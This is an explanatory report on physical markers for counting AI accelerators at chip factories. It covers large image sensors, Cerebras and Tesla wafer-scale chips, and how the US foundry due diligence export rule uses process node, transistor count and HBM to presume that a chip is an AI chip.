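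That number depends on where in its range Nvidia uses its biggest die. In 2020 it also used GA102 in the $699 RTX 3080, and the RTX 3080, 3080 Ti and 3090 are still in 2.1% of computers in Steam's survey, twice the combined share of the RTX 4090 and 5090. The RTX 5080 makes up 10 to 13% of current cards in the survey, so a large die in that model would add 4 to 5 million a year.

Lowering the die-size threshold would have an even greater effect. An inspectorate might want to lower it if accelerator makers switch to dies below 429 mm² to suit high-NA machines. At 400 mm², the marker would still exclude the 378 mm² die in the RTX 5080 and 5070 Ti. At 350 mm², it would flag both models, which together sell an estimated 8 to 11 million units a year, and AMD's RX 9070. But the market is shrinking. Peddie expects graphics board shipments to fall to 33.6 million in 2028, and attributes the third-quarter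 decline partly to AI demand, which has absorbed the supply of memory and pushed up prices.

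## Image sensors larger than one exposure

An image sensor turns the light from a camera's lens into electrical signals. In many digital cameras, the sensor is too big for an ordinary lithography machine to print in one exposure. A full-frame sensor, the usual size in professional cameras, measures 36 by 24 mm, or 864 mm². That is just above the reticle limit of 858 mm², so the die-size marker would flag every full-frame sensor.

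### Why optics sets the size

Moving a logic circuit to a denser process makes the chip smaller. A camera sensor stays the same size, because it has to cover the image that the lens projects. Camera makers took the full-frame size from 35 mm film, so that existing lenses would still give the same view. A sensor of width w behind a lens of focal length f records a horizontal angle of

angle = 2 arctan(w / 2f)

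With a 50 mm lens, a full-frame sensor covers about 40 degrees. APS-C, the most common smaller format, is about 23.5 mm wide and covers only 26 degrees with the same lens.

A larger sensor also collects more light. Photons arrive at random, so a count of N photons typically varies by about √N, which gives a signal-to-noise ratio of about √N. A full-frame sensor has about 2.4 times the area of an APS-C sensor. At the same exposure, it collects about 2.4 times as many photons, so its signal-to-noise ratio is about 1.5 times as high, regardless of how dense the manufacturing process is.

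Shrinking the pixels has limits too, because more light spills into neighbouring pixels as a pixel's width approaches the wavelength of light. Science & Tech Frontiers' *What Is a Camera Sensor's "Process Node," Really* (2026) gives a pixel width of 4.16 micrometres for Sony's full-frame Alpha 1 and 1.12 micrometres or less for modern phone cameras. Makers nevertheless use similar processes for the pixels of both.

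A full-frame sensor exceeds the reticle limit by only 6 mm² in area, but its 36 mm side is 3 mm too long for the exposure field. Its 24 mm side fits within the field's 26 mm side. The die is even larger because it needs circuits and connections around the light-sensitive area. *Systematic experimental study on stitching techniques of CMOS image sensors* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2016) describes a 42-megapixel sensor of 28.3 by 38.8 mm, or about 1,100 mm², which exceeds the exposure field in both dimensions. More expensive medium-format cameras have sensors of about 44 by 33 mm, or 1,452 mm², which is 1.7 times the reticle limit.

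### Printing a sensor in pieces

The usual solution is stitching, in which the machine builds one sensor from several exposures placed edge to edge. It works as follows:

1. The designer divides the sensor into blocks. One block contains a piece of the pixel array, and others contain the edges and corners with their readout circuits.
2. The mask maker puts one copy of each block on the mask, with gaps between them.
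3. Inside the lithography machine, movable blades cover everything on the mask except one block. The machine prints this block, moves the wafer by the block's width and prints it again, until the pixel array is complete.
4. The machine uncovers the other blocks in turn and prints the edges and corners. Neighbouring exposures overlap slightly so that the wires meet.
5. The fab finishes the layer as usual and starts the next.

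Harvest Imaging, an image sensor consultancy, gives an example in which the pixel block repeats six times. If these blocks form two rows of three with a border on every side, the edges need ten more exposures and the corners need four. One sensor then takes 20 exposures per layer, compared with one for an ordinary die.

A maker can also spread the blocks over several masks, so each piece of the pixel array can be as large as a full exposure field. According to Harvest Imaging (2016), Philips made the first large sensors of this kind this way. Fitting everything on one mask means smaller blocks, more seams and a slower process, but it is much more common because extra mask sets are expensive.

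Stitching makes masks less useful to an inspector. A mask with a single circuit reveals a large die, but a stitched sensor's mask carries various smaller blocks, which an inspector could mistake for several small products. The wafer is easier to interpret. By the dies-per-wafer formula, it holds about 44 dies of the size that Zhu and colleagues describe, each visibly longer than an exposure field.

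This suggests adding an upper limit of 858 mm² to the die-size marker, alongside the lower limit of 600 mm². The upper limit would exclude full-frame and medium-format sensors without inspectors needing any information about the manufacturing process. It would also exclude wafer-scale AI chips, so inspectors would have to look for those separately.

### Machines with a wider field

A few lithography machines can print a full-frame sensor in one exposure. Canon (2023) introduced one with a field of 50 by 50 mm, almost three times the standard area, and named full-frame sensors as an intended use. The machine uses the same lens as a 2015 model, according to Canon's *FPA-5550iX*. The lens shrinks the mask pattern by only a factor of two, so the pattern measures 100 by 100 mm and fits easily on a standard six-inch mask. Canon's *FPA-5550iX Stepper* promotes the machine as a way to avoid stitching,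 which can reduce yield.

A second Canon machine prints a field of 33 by 42.2 mm at a reduction of 3.125, so its mask pattern measures 103 by 132 mm, almost exactly the area that a standard scanner uses. The field is larger only because the machine shrinks the pattern less.

| Sensor format | Light-sensitive area | Standard field, 26 × 33 mm | Canon scanner, 33 × 42.2 mm | Canon stepper, 50 × 50 mm |
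|---|---|---|---|---|
| APS-C | about 370 mm² | fits | fits | fits |
| Full-frame | 864 mm² | too long | fits | fits |
| Medium format | about 1,452 mm² | too large | slightly too long | fits |

Both machines print coarse features, no finer than 130 nanometres for the scanner and 500 for the stepper. A leading-edge EUV machine can print lines about a tenth as wide as the scanner's. Sensor makers may still have to stitch the finest layers and use a wide-field machine for the rest. A production line with only machines like these can't make a modern accelerator, so an inspector who knows the equipment could leave the whole line out of the count.

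### Sensors the size of a wafer

X-ray sensors can be much larger than camera sensors. A hospital X-ray machine has no lens to shrink the image, so the sensor must be at least as big as the part of the body it records. *Large area CMOS image sensor design*, by the sensor maker ISDI, describes stitched sensors almost as large as the largest rectangle that fits on a wafer.

Zhu and colleagues made an experimental image sensor with 1.8 billion pixels on a 300 mm wafer. The sensor measures 203 by 179 mm, and its area of about 36,300 mm² is equal to more than 42 exposure fields. It covers just over half of the wafer and has about four-fifths the area of the largest rectangle that would fit.

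At the defect rate used earlier for the H100, 0.1 per square centimetre, a sensor this big would have 36 defects on average, so a perfect one would practically never occur. Many defects do little harm because they disable a single pixel, which software can fill in from its neighbours. A fault in wiring that many pixels share is more serious.

Particle physicists at CERN's ALICE experiment are also building large sensors, replacing the innermost part of their detector with stitched sensors 266 mm long. *Overview of the ALICE ITS3 Upgrade* (2026) explains that moving from a 180 nm process to a 65 nm one made this possible, partly because fabs typically run the newer process on 300 mm wafers. A 266 mm sensor would not fit on the 200 mm wafers used for older processes. The sensors also carry their own power and signal wiring, so the detector needs no separate flexible circuits, which would put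 extra material in the particles' path.

*Yield and performance validation of the Monolithic Stitched Sensor (MOSS)* (2025) describes an earlier prototype whose mask has three blocks: a left end, a right end and a sensor unit that the fab repeats in a row between them.

### Stacked sensors

A basic sensor has its pixels and readout circuits on the same piece of silicon, while a stacked sensor is made from two wafers, one of pixels and one of logic. The fab turns the pixel wafer face down and presses it onto the logic wafer so that copper pads on their surfaces join. It then grinds the back of the pixel wafer until light can reach the pixels, adds colour filters and tiny lenses, and cuts both wafers at once. Sony began mass production of stacked sensors in 2013, according to Science & Tech Frontiers.

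Stacked image sensors use 3D bonding, the technique Intel uses to stack the small core dies in its Clearwater Forest processor. Signals pass straight through the joined pads between layers, rather than sideways between neighbouring dies as in 2.5D packaging. A stacked sensor has no interposer, so the interposer marker does not flag it, and making it uses no CoWoS or EMIB capacity.

Some sensors have a third layer. In 2017 Sony put a wafer of ordinary memory between the pixels and the logic to hold images captured faster than the sensor can send them out. This memory is stacked in the same package as logic, but it isn't HBM, so a check for HBM should be worded to exclude it.

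Stacking affects the die-size marker because the two wafers have to match, so a full-frame stacked sensor needs a logic die as large as its pixel die. An inspector who examined the wafers before bonding would count two large dies for each finished sensor. The logic die could also be mistaken for another large chip, because it has neither the uniform pixel grid nor the clear window of a finished sensor.

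### Which processes the layers use

Pixels work better on older processes. According to Science & Tech Frontiers, thick insulating layers, clean silicon and less heating during manufacture all reduce false signals in the dark, and newer processes tend to be worse in these respects. Pixel layers are therefore still made on processes between about 65 and 110 nm. The Alpha 1's is made at 90 nm.

The logic layer benefits from denser circuits, like any other digital chip. The Alpha 1 uses a 40 nm logic layer. In 2020, Samsung described a phone sensor with a 14 nm logic layer, which cut the sensor's power by 29% compared with a 28 nm version. The 14 nm process appears to be the newest that any maker has documented for an image sensor.

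Recent announcements have not clearly gone beyond it. F4News' *IEDM Image Sensors Session Dec 10 (today!)* (2025) lists research on pixels with fin-shaped transistors and on a 0.43-micrometre pixel built from three bonded wafers. The fin-shaped transistors are meant to reduce noise in the pixel. Leading-edge logic chips have used them too, but the shape alone does not imply a leading-edge process.

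The most important announcement came in August, when TSMC (2026) and Sony agreed to form a joint venture in Kumamoto, Japan, to make phone sensors on "advanced manufacturing process technology" from 2029, but they did not name the process. In *TSMC commits JPY282 billion to Sony sensor JV*, Chen puts Sony's existing process at 40 nm, so even 22 nm would be a clear advance.

TSMC's other plants in the area are only a weak hint of which process the sensor venture will use, because the venture will be in a separate Sony building. LaPedus reports in *TSMC, Sony Form Image Sensor Joint Venture* that TSMC's first Kumamoto factory runs processes from 28 to 12 nm and that a second is due to start 3 nm production in 2028. One reason to expect denser logic eventually is that the companies want sensors to support more precise object recognition in robots and vehicles, according to TrendForce's *TSMC,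 Sony Reportedly Plan JPY 1 Trillion JV for Image Sensors* (2026).

A filter for leading-edge processes removes every image sensor whose process is public, and so would a looser filter set at 7 nm to keep the A100 in the count. A filter set at 16 nm would let Samsung's logic layer through, but the sensor's 12 million pixels of 1.4 micrometres cover only about 24 mm², so the die-size marker would not flag it.

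The joint venture could create an exception to the process filter after 2029, but probably not to both tests together, because it will make phone sensors, and the largest now in use have a light-sensitive area of only about 116 mm². An exception to both would need a full-frame sensor with a leading-edge logic layer. Its maker would have to stitch that layer on the most expensive lithography machines, for a camera that might sell a few hundred thousand units.

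There is little commercial reason to do that. LaPedus's *Sony, TSMC Form CMOS Image Sensor JV* cites an estimate by the research firm Yole Group that sensor sales were worth $23.2 billion in 2024, with phones the main source of growth. At an assumed price of $200 to $400 each, 2.5 million full-frame sensors would bring in only 2 to 4% of that total.

### How many large sensors ship each year

Nearly every large sensor for photography goes into a camera with interchangeable lenses. The Camera & Imaging Products Association (CIPA), a Japanese trade body, publishes shipments of these cameras by sensor size. Digital Camera World's *More photographers choose APS-C and Micro Four Thirds over full frame* puts 2025 shipments at 2.54 million cameras with full-frame or larger sensors and 4.45 million with smaller ones. The full-frame total was slightly lower than in 2024, according to PetaPixel's *Camera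 Shipments Increased for Consecutive Years for the First Time* (2026).

Shipments have fallen much further this year. PetaPixel's *Compact Camera Sales Are Still Booming Amid Growing Photo Industry* (2026) reports that shipments of full-frame and larger cameras from January to April were about 80% of the previous year's level. Stout (2026) reports in *CIPA August 2026* that full-frame shipments were still down 20% at the end of August, and in *CIPA October 2026* that shipments of all cameras were down 23% in October.

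A 20% fall for the whole year would leave about 2.03 million cameras. CIPA does not count makers outside Japan, such as Leica, and large sensors also go into cinema and industrial cameras. Adding roughly 100,000 for these gives a working estimate of 2.1 million sensors in 2026, with a plausible range of 1.8 to 2.5 million.

If a quarter of the sensors are stacked, the matching logic dies add about 500,000, for a total of 2.6 million large dies. That is more than the estimated 1.75 million non-AI GB202 graphics dies. In a year with 10 million accelerators of two large dies each, the sensor and logic dies would be more than a tenth of all large dies in a count that included every manufacturing process and had no upper size limit. At 44 dies per wafer, they would take about 59,000 wafers before losses to defects.

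X-ray sensors could add many more wafers, though there seems to be no public figure for how many are made. The largest take up a whole wafer each, so 20,000 of them would use as many wafers as 880,000 full-frame dies.

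## Wafer-scale engines

The US company Cerebras makes an AI accelerator from a whole wafer. Its Wafer-Scale Engine (WSE) is a single piece of silicon about 215 mm on each side, with an area 54 times the reticle limit. Customers use it mainly to train and run AI models, so a marker that misses it gives a false negative, as most of the simple checks do.

### How a wafer becomes one chip

Cerebras wanted to keep as much data traffic as possible inside one chip, so it chose not to cut the wafer into separate dies, according to the prospectus for its stock-market listing (Cerebras, 2026).

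TSMC prints the same circuit 84 times on each Cerebras wafer, in a 12 by 7 grid, according to *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026). On an ordinary wafer, narrow gaps called scribe lines separate the dies, and a saw later cuts along them. *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems* (2025) says that Cerebras and TSMC instead run wires across these gaps. Neighbouring dies can then exchange data at the same rate as two parts of one die. The fab prints the wires with offset exposures, according to *Theseus* (2024), which suggests that it shifts the exposure grid so that one exposure covers the border between two dies. Large image sensors also join neighbouring exposures, but with much coarser features.

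The circuit consists of hundreds of thousands of small cores. *Stencil Computations on Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine* (2026) describes each core in the current version, the WSE-3, as a processor with its own router and 48 KB of memory. A core communicates directly only with its four neighbours.

These small cores also solve the problem of defects. At the rate used earlier for the H100, a chip this size would have 46 defects on average. Each core takes up only about 0.05 mm², so those defects would disable roughly 46 cores. The WSE-3 has 970,000 cores and needs 900,000, which leaves 70,000 spares. It has far more spares than defects, presumably because a spare has to be near the core it replaces and because some cores work but are too slow. *Wafer-scale Computing* (2023) explains that spare links reconnect the cores around a fault, so the grid still appears complete to software.

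Xie and colleagues report that Cerebras orders custom masks for the upper wiring layers of every batch of wafers, to route around that batch's defective cores. This is expensive, but nearly every wafer from TSMC ends up in a working machine. The custom masks could also help an inspector, because a fab would rarely need new wiring masks for each batch of an ordinary product.

The finished chip draws about 25 kW, roughly as much as 35 H100s. At about one volt, that is 25,000 amperes, too much to bring in from the edges, so Cerebras mounts 84 power converters, one for each exposure, on a circuit board directly behind the wafer. Coolant flows at about 100 litres per minute through a copper plate pressed against the other side of the wafer. The silicon and the circuit board expand by different amounts as they heat up, and across 215 mm the difference would crack an ordinary package. A flexible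 connector between the wafer and the board absorbs the movement, and the copper plate can slide.

### WSE-3 and WSE-3 Turbo

The first version, from 2019, used a 16 nm process. The later ones have the same area, 46,225 mm²:

| Version | Process | Transistors | Cores in use | On-chip memory | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WSE-2 | 7 nm | 2.6 trillion | 850,000 | 40 GB | about 23 kW |
| WSE-3 (2024) | 5 nm | 4 trillion | 900,000 | 44 GB | 25 to 27 kW |
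| WSE-3 Turbo (2026) | 5 nm | 4 trillion | 900,000 | 44 GB | about 54 kW (implied) |

Cerebras announced the Turbo in August together with the CS-4, a rack that holds three of them. The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system* questions whether the chip is new, since its transistors, cores, memory and process all match the WSE-3's. Xie, Shan and Chu (2026), in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*, attribute the Turbo's performance, twice the WSE-3's, to a higher clock speed and more power. Cerebras has not published the Turbo's power consumption, so the figure in the table comes from ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Intros Faster WSE-3 Turbo Processor and First Rack-Scale CS-4 System* (2026), which infers it from the company's statement that the new rack can deliver twice as much power to each wafer.

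### What each check would find

A rule based on finished die area flags the WSE-3, unless the rule has the 858 mm² upper limit suggested earlier for excluding large image sensors. A filter for leading-edge processes would exclude the sensors and keep the WSE-3, but it would also exclude the 7 nm WSE-2.

An inspector who measures the pattern on the wafer inside the fab, however, would probably record 84 medium-sized dies and flag none of them. Each of the 84 exposures is about 18 by 31 mm, or 550 mm², just below the 600 mm² threshold, and the wires across the gaps are far too fine to see without a microscope. Lowering the threshold to 500 mm² would flag the wafer, but the inspector would then count 84 accelerators instead of one.

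Inspectors looking for an interposer would miss the WSE-3 because its package contains only one die. The chip also does not go through the packaging lines they would watch most closely. After TSMC makes the wafer, the Taiwanese company ASE adds more layers of wiring, and Cerebras does the final packaging itself in Sunnyvale, California. Organic interposers use similar wiring layers, but those on the WSE-3 do not join separate dies.

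A check for HBM also misses the WSE-3, because Cerebras instead uses SRAM, a faster kind of memory made on the same silicon as the cores. Memory speed matters because a processor has to read most or all of the model from memory to produce each word of an answer. The prospectus gives the example of a model with 70 billion parameters, which takes up 140 GB. The WSE-3 can read 21 petabytes per second from its SRAM, 2,625 times as much as Nvidia's B200 accelerator can read from HBM.

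SRAM's drawback is its low capacity. The example model would fill more than three WSE-3s, while a single current Blackwell package with 288 GB of HBM could hold two copies. Larger models can use ordinary memory outside the chip, up to 1.2 petabytes according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). A test that required 70 GB of memory in the package would therefore miss the WSE-3 even if SRAM counted toward the total.

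Xie and colleagues group Cerebras with Groq, whose accelerators also lack HBM and whose technology Nvidia licensed in December 2025. If fast answers remain valuable, more accelerators may be built without HBM and so lack one of the two features that Scher and colleagues use to recognise an AI chip.

### Tested dies on a wafer-sized carrier

System-on-wafer packaging also produces a wafer-sized processor, but from separate dies. The best-known example is Dojo, which Tesla designed to train its driving software. The fab cuts up its wafers as usual and tests the dies, which Tesla calls D1. TSMC then places the good ones side by side on a wafer-sized carrier and connects them with layers of fine wiring. Each module has 25 D1 dies of 645 mm², made on a 7 nm process.

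As in a multi-die FPGA, a defect ruins only one die. But according to *Wafer-scale Computing*, data slows down more at the border between dies than on a Cerebras wafer, though it still moves much faster than in an ordinary cluster.

Dojo is easier to detect. The D1 is a large die, and the wiring that joins the dies counts as an interposer under the definition used here:

| Check | Cerebras WSE-3 | Tesla Dojo module |
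|---|---|---|
| Finished die of 600 mm² or more | flag | flag |
| Finished die of 600 to 858 mm² | no flag | flag |
| Exposure pattern of 600 mm² or more | no flag | flag |
| 2.5D packaging | no flag | flag |
| HBM in the package | no flag | no flag |

In 2025 TSMC announced SoW-X, a wafer-sized version of CoWoS that can include HBM, with volume production planned for 2027. All of these checks should detect an accelerator that combined large dies and HBM in such a package. Counting accelerators would still be a problem, because one package could contain as much processing power as a whole rack of today's accelerators.

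### Simulations on the same chip

Scientists also use the WSE for work unrelated to AI. Many physical simulations divide space into a grid and repeatedly update each point from its neighbours, which suits a chip whose cores communicate with their neighbours.

Two published results show how large the gain can be:

- **Fluid flow.** Rocki, Van Essendelft and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Stencil-Code Computation on a Wafer-Scale Processor*, used the first WSE to solve the kind of equations that take up most of the time in a fluid simulation. It was about 200 times as fast as 16,384 processor cores of Joule, a US government supercomputer. The WSE did much of the work with 16-bit numbers, which are less precise than the 64-bit numbers usual in this field.
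- **Molecular dynamics.** Santos and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the Molecular Dynamics Timescale Barrier Using a Wafer-Scale System*, simulated up to 800,000 metal atoms and gave each atom its own core. The simulation advanced 179 times as fast as on Frontier, one of the world's most powerful supercomputers. A problem this small can't use most of Frontier's processors, so the result does not mean that one wafer can do the work of 179 Frontiers.

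The prospectus also mentions speedups of more than 1,000 times on "more exotic workloads", but it names neither the workloads nor the baseline.

These results are not a good reason to classify some units as non-AI chips, because the hardware is the same for every customer and a laboratory that uses it for simulations could later run a language model. Scientific customers also appear to buy only a small share. In 2025, 86% of Cerebras's revenue came from an AI university in Abu Dhabi and the technology group G42, which use the systems for AI. Even if every other customer had bought them only for simulations, that would be 14% of sales. An agreement should therefore count every WSE as an accelerator at the factory. It could still exempt a machine in a known laboratory, but the exemption would have to be applied at the site where the machine runs.

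### How many wafers Cerebras uses

Chip counts convert easily to wafer counts because each wafer becomes one chip and almost none fail. Cerebras does not appear to publish how many chips it makes, but its filings and contracts allow several estimates.

The prospectus, dated May 2026, lists more than 100 exaflops across all deployed systems. That is equivalent to at least 800 WSE-3s at the advertised 125 petaflops each, or somewhat more chips if part of the total comes from older ones.

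Cerebras's spending gives an upper limit on the number of systems it built in 2025. The hardware it sold that year cost it $205 million, and it spent another $383 million on property and equipment, mainly systems for its own cloud service. Xie and colleagues estimate that the parts for one system cost about $350,000 before memory prices rose. At that price, the two sums would pay for about 1,700 systems, but both also cover other costs, so the true number was lower.

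Production is growing quickly because of one contract, in which OpenAI agreed to buy 750 megawatts of Cerebras capacity, in stages from 2026 to 2028, for more than $20 billion. If 70% of that power reaches the wafers and the rest goes to pumps, cooling and other equipment, it would supply about 21,000 WSE-3s at 25 kW or 9,700 Turbos at 54 kW. The Turbo was due to ship from the third quarter of 2026, according to Futurum Group's *Cerebras CS-4 Makes the Rack the New Chip* (2026), so the total is likely to be 10,000 to 15,000 wafers.

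Only a small part of that was running by the autumn. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026) gives third-quarter revenue of $142 million from cloud and other services, equivalent to about $570 million a year. The OpenAI contract comes to $7 to $9 million per megawatt per year, assuming each stage runs for three or four years. At that price, the revenue corresponds to 64 to 85 megawatts, or about 1,800 to 2,400 WSE-3s. Cerebras must be adding capacity fast, because it expects total revenue to rise from $211 million in the third quarter to between $310 and $330 million in the fourth, according to EconoTimes' *Cerebras Core Revenue Beats Forecasts as Microsoft Deal Could Add 2027 Sales* (2026).

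A reasonable estimate for 2026 is 3,000 wafers, with a range of 1,500 to 5,000. The OpenAI contract alone would require about 3,500 to 6,000 wafers a year in 2027 and 2028. Other customers would add to this. Amazon has signed a term sheet to install Cerebras systems in its data centres, and revenue from a new agreement with Microsoft could begin in early 2027. OpenAI also has an option on a further 1.25 gigawatts by the end of 2030.

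Making 3,000 WSE-3s would take 3,000 wafers, about 1% of the more than 300,000 needed for ten million accelerators with two H100-sized dies each. But each WSE-3 has much more computing power than an H100. Its advertised 125 petaflops assumes that the chip can skip most multiplications by zero. Without this assumption, Xie and colleagues put the figure at 15.6 petaflops, about as much as 16 H100s. A factory count that missed 3,000 WSE-3s would therefore miss the equivalent of about 47,000 H100s.

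That comparison somewhat overstates the value of wafer-scale engines for training the largest models. Each WSE-3 exchanges data with the outside at only 150 gigabytes per second, a sixth of the rate of a single data-centre Blackwell in each direction. Cerebras and its partners have trained large models on these systems, but the OpenAI contract is for running models, which suits the chip better.

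## A US export rule that presumes advanced chips are AI chips

US export law already applies a test of this kind at the factory. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), which runs US export controls, published what lawyers call the foundry due diligence rule. A foundry makes chips to other companies' designs. When a foundry or packaging company wants to export a logic chip made on a 16/14 nm or newer process, it must presume that the chip is a controlled AI chip. The presumption also covers any logic chip with non-planar transistors, such as fin-shaped ones, whatever the process is called. A company that cannot rebut the presumption must meet all the licence requirements for controlled chips.

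The rule took effect on 16 January 2025, and companies had to comply from 31 January. Its presumption covers almost every modern phone, server and graphics processor, so the rule would be unworkable if the presumption could not be overcome for most chips.

The rule also presumes that the chip was "designed or marketed for datacenters". Without this, a foundry could use the October 2023 exemption to clear a chip with a lower performance score just by accepting a customer's word that it is for desktop computers.

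### The earlier warning sign

Before 2025, foundries had a list of warning signs called red flags. Red Flag 19 applied to any product with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. A foundry that received such an order had to ask about the end use, the buyer and the destination. If doubts remained, it was supposed to seek the bureau's advice or apply for a licence.

The bureau gave several reasons why this was not enough. One was that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could also exceed the performance limits, and the red flag gave foundries no guidance on them. For example, Nvidia would need a licence to sell its RTX 5080 to China as a data-centre chip, even though the chip has no HBM and, assuming it is as dense as Nvidia's larger GB202 die, only about 46 billion transistors.

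A customer could also order a die just under the threshold and have a different company package it into something more powerful, so the foundry might never see the finished product. Even a foundry that did its own packaging could have trouble assessing the chip, because its contract might forbid it to analyse the design file, and the bureau noted that performance is hard to judge from that file anyway. Scher and colleagues are more optimistic, calling AI chips and other chips "easily differentiated".

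The bureau therefore chose criteria that are easier to verify, namely the process used and the number of transistors in the finished package. A foundry always knows which process it used, and it can work out the transistor count with the packager. The new threshold is 30 billion transistors.

The rule does not explain how that number was derived, and states only that a chip below it is very unlikely to be an advanced AI chip. Weak AI chips can fit under it. The lowest controlled score is 1,600, for data-centre chips that also reach the limit on score per square millimetre. If performance shrank in proportion to area, a smaller version of the RTX 5080 would reach 1,600 with about 170 mm² of silicon and 21 billion transistors. Its score would be about a tenth of the H100's, so a buyer would need many of them.

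### Three ways to rebut the presumption

A foundry or packager can clear a chip in any of these ways:

1. **The designer vouches for it.** An approved or authorised designer supplies a datasheet or other statement showing that the chip's performance is below the controlled level. The transistor count does not matter.
2. **The foundry packages it.** The foundry does the packaging outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, and attests that the finished package is below the transistor line.
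3. **An approved packager handles it.** A packaging company on the bureau's list makes the same attestation.

The original list of approved designers had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Cerebras. The list of approved packagers had 24, including TSMC, Intel, Samsung and ASE. The bureau chose them based on factors including export-control records, trading history and headquarters location.

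Authorised designers are companies that the bureau has not yet approved. They must be headquartered in Taiwan or in certain countries that mostly cooperate with the US on export controls, and they cannot have a parent company in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. They must also give the foundry information that it passes to the bureau every quarter, including product names and the number of chips sold. The foundry also fills in a questionnaire about each of these customers, which covers, for example, whether the company lacks a website, whether it is overpaying, and whether a freight company is listed as the final destination.

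These reports come close to the factory count that a treaty inspector would want, but they cover only authorised designers. Nvidia and most other large accelerator designers are on the separate approved list, so the reports leave out most of the chips an inspector would want to count.

For the two packaging routes, the transistor limit depends on the year of export and on whether the package has HBM. A package with fewer than 30 billion transistors passes in any year. A package without HBM also passes if it has fewer than 35 billion and the export is "completed in 2027", or fewer than 40 billion and the export takes place in 2029 or later. No higher limit is given for 2028, so read literally, the limit for packages without HBM drops back to 30 billion that year, which is probably a drafting mistake. The paragraph that restates the presumption contains a clearer mistake. As printed, it applies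 the presumption to packages *below* 30 billion transistors, but the bureau's own explanation is correct.

HBM is therefore a legal marker as well as a physical one. The same control list entry defines it as memory that delivers more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of its package or stack, whether or not it follows the industry's HBM standard. Each graphics memory chip on an RTX 5090 delivers 112 gigabytes per second, so it would count as HBM only if its package were smaller than 56 mm², about a third of its actual size.

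Under the rule, any amount of HBM disqualifies a chip from the higher transistor limit. This applies to a router chip with one memory stack and a processor like the Xeon Max as well as to AI accelerators.

### Transistor count as a measure of area

The rule gives companies two ways to count transistors. The quick way multiplies the area of the die by the density of the process:

approximate count = transistors per mm² × area in mm²

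The density is the number of transistors that the process can fit into a square millimetre. Real chips seldom reach it because some circuits take more room. The bureau acknowledges that the resulting transistor count may be much too high, but a chip that passes on an overestimate would also pass on the true count. In borderline cases, a company can instead count the transistors by running standard design software on the chip's layout file.

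The quick method makes the transistor line a limit on die area, and a denser process lowers that limit. Published figures for Nvidia's chips give a rough idea of how fast this happens:

| Chip | Process | Million transistors per mm² | Area with 30 billion | Area with 40 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA102 (2020) | 8 nm | 45 | 666 mm² | 888 mm² |
| A100 (2020) | 7 nm | 65 | 459 mm² | 612 mm² |
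| H100 (2022) | 5 nm class | 98 | 305 mm² | 407 mm² |
| GB202 (2025) | 5 nm class | 123 | 244 mm² | 325 mm² |

The areas would be even smaller at the full density of each process. At the density of Nvidia's older V100, a die with 30 billion transistors would be too big to print in one exposure, so the 30-billion-transistor threshold would apply only to packages with several dies. On the H100's process, that many transistors would fit in about half the 600 mm² used here for a large die.

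The threshold is due to rise by a third over four years, from 30 to 40 billion transistors. Transistor density rose by half between the A100 and the H100 alone, so transistor counts in ordinary chips will probably grow faster than the threshold, even with on-chip memory shrinking more slowly. For packages with HBM, the threshold stays at 30 billion.

The count also includes the transistors on every logic die in the package made at 16/14 nm or below. It excludes HBM, because HBM is memory, and interposers that contain only wiring. Counting these dies together makes it harder to stay under the threshold by splitting a chip. The count would cover an accelerator made entirely of 400 mm² dies, which the die-size marker misses, and the Cerebras WSE-3, which has four trillion transistors but no HBM or interposer.

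However, the transistor threshold produces many more false positives. Neither marker flags AMD's EPYC Turin, but its largest model has about 1,020 mm² of compute dies, which would hold 100 billion transistors even at the H100's density. The threshold would also cover the RTX 5080, Apple's M3 Max laptop chip and many other mass-market products. In practice, the rule rarely affects them because AMD, Nvidia and Apple are all approved designers.

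### How the Tomahawk 4 fares

Broadcom's Tomahawk 4 network switch chip is a good test of the lines because it is so close to them. It has just over 31 billion transistors and no HBM. If its designer had no special status, the result would depend on the year:

| Export completed in | Line without HBM | Result for the Tomahawk 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 or 2026 | 30 billion | above the line, so the presumption stands |
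| 2027 | 35 billion | below the line |
| 2028 | 30 billion, read literally | above the line |
| 2029 or later | 40 billion | below the line |

These results assume that the foundry or packager uses the layout file. The quick method, which multiplies transistor density by die area, would probably give a different answer. If the 7 nm process fits 90 million transistors per square millimetre, the chip's estimated area of 470 to 858 mm² would hold 42 to 77 billion transistors, and the chip would fail in every year. A foundry whose contract bars it from analysing the layout file would have no better estimate.

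Broadcom avoids this because, as an approved designer, it can give the foundry a datasheet showing that the chip's AI performance is below the limits. That should be easy, since AI performance is measured by the multiply-and-add operations that neural networks use, and a switch chip mainly does other work.

The same chip from a little-known company could need a licence. This makes sense for export control, where the main worry is that an unfamiliar customer may be a front for someone else. It would be less useful under a treaty, because a government could use its best-known chip company to build accelerators in secret.

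### The industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99% of the US chip industry by revenue, sent the bureau its comments in March 2025. The association accepted the need for export controls but asked for several exemptions. The bureau published the reasons below with the rule, before it received these comments.

The broadest request was to exempt every chip with fewer than ten billion transistors. The association argued that such chips are far below the threshold and unlikely to be used to train AI. The bureau's concern about packaging applies here too. At the H100's density, a die with ten billion transistors would be about 100 mm², and eight of these dies in one package would have as many transistors as an H100. The association anticipated part of this problem and suggested, as a fallback, limiting the exemption to chips without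 HBM or an equivalent, such as a fast connection to other dies. That would be a reasonable compromise if foundries could check for these connections, but some contracts may not allow them to.

The association also made two requests about test wafers, which several customers often share to try out their designs cheaply. Each customer receives a few hundred dies. The association said these were too few for AI use and asked the bureau to exempt them, or at least to let the foundry itself attest to each die's transistor count. It proposed that any limit be 600 bare dies or ten wafers per production run for each end user.

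For small chips, the two halves of that limit allow very different quantities. Ten wafers hold about 630 dies the size of an H100, but about 6,400 dies of 100 mm², enough for 800 packages of eight dies each before losses to defects. That is still small compared with a training cluster. The greater risk is repeated orders. The bureau reports persistent attempts to evade its controls through intermediaries and shell companies, and each company could place its own order.

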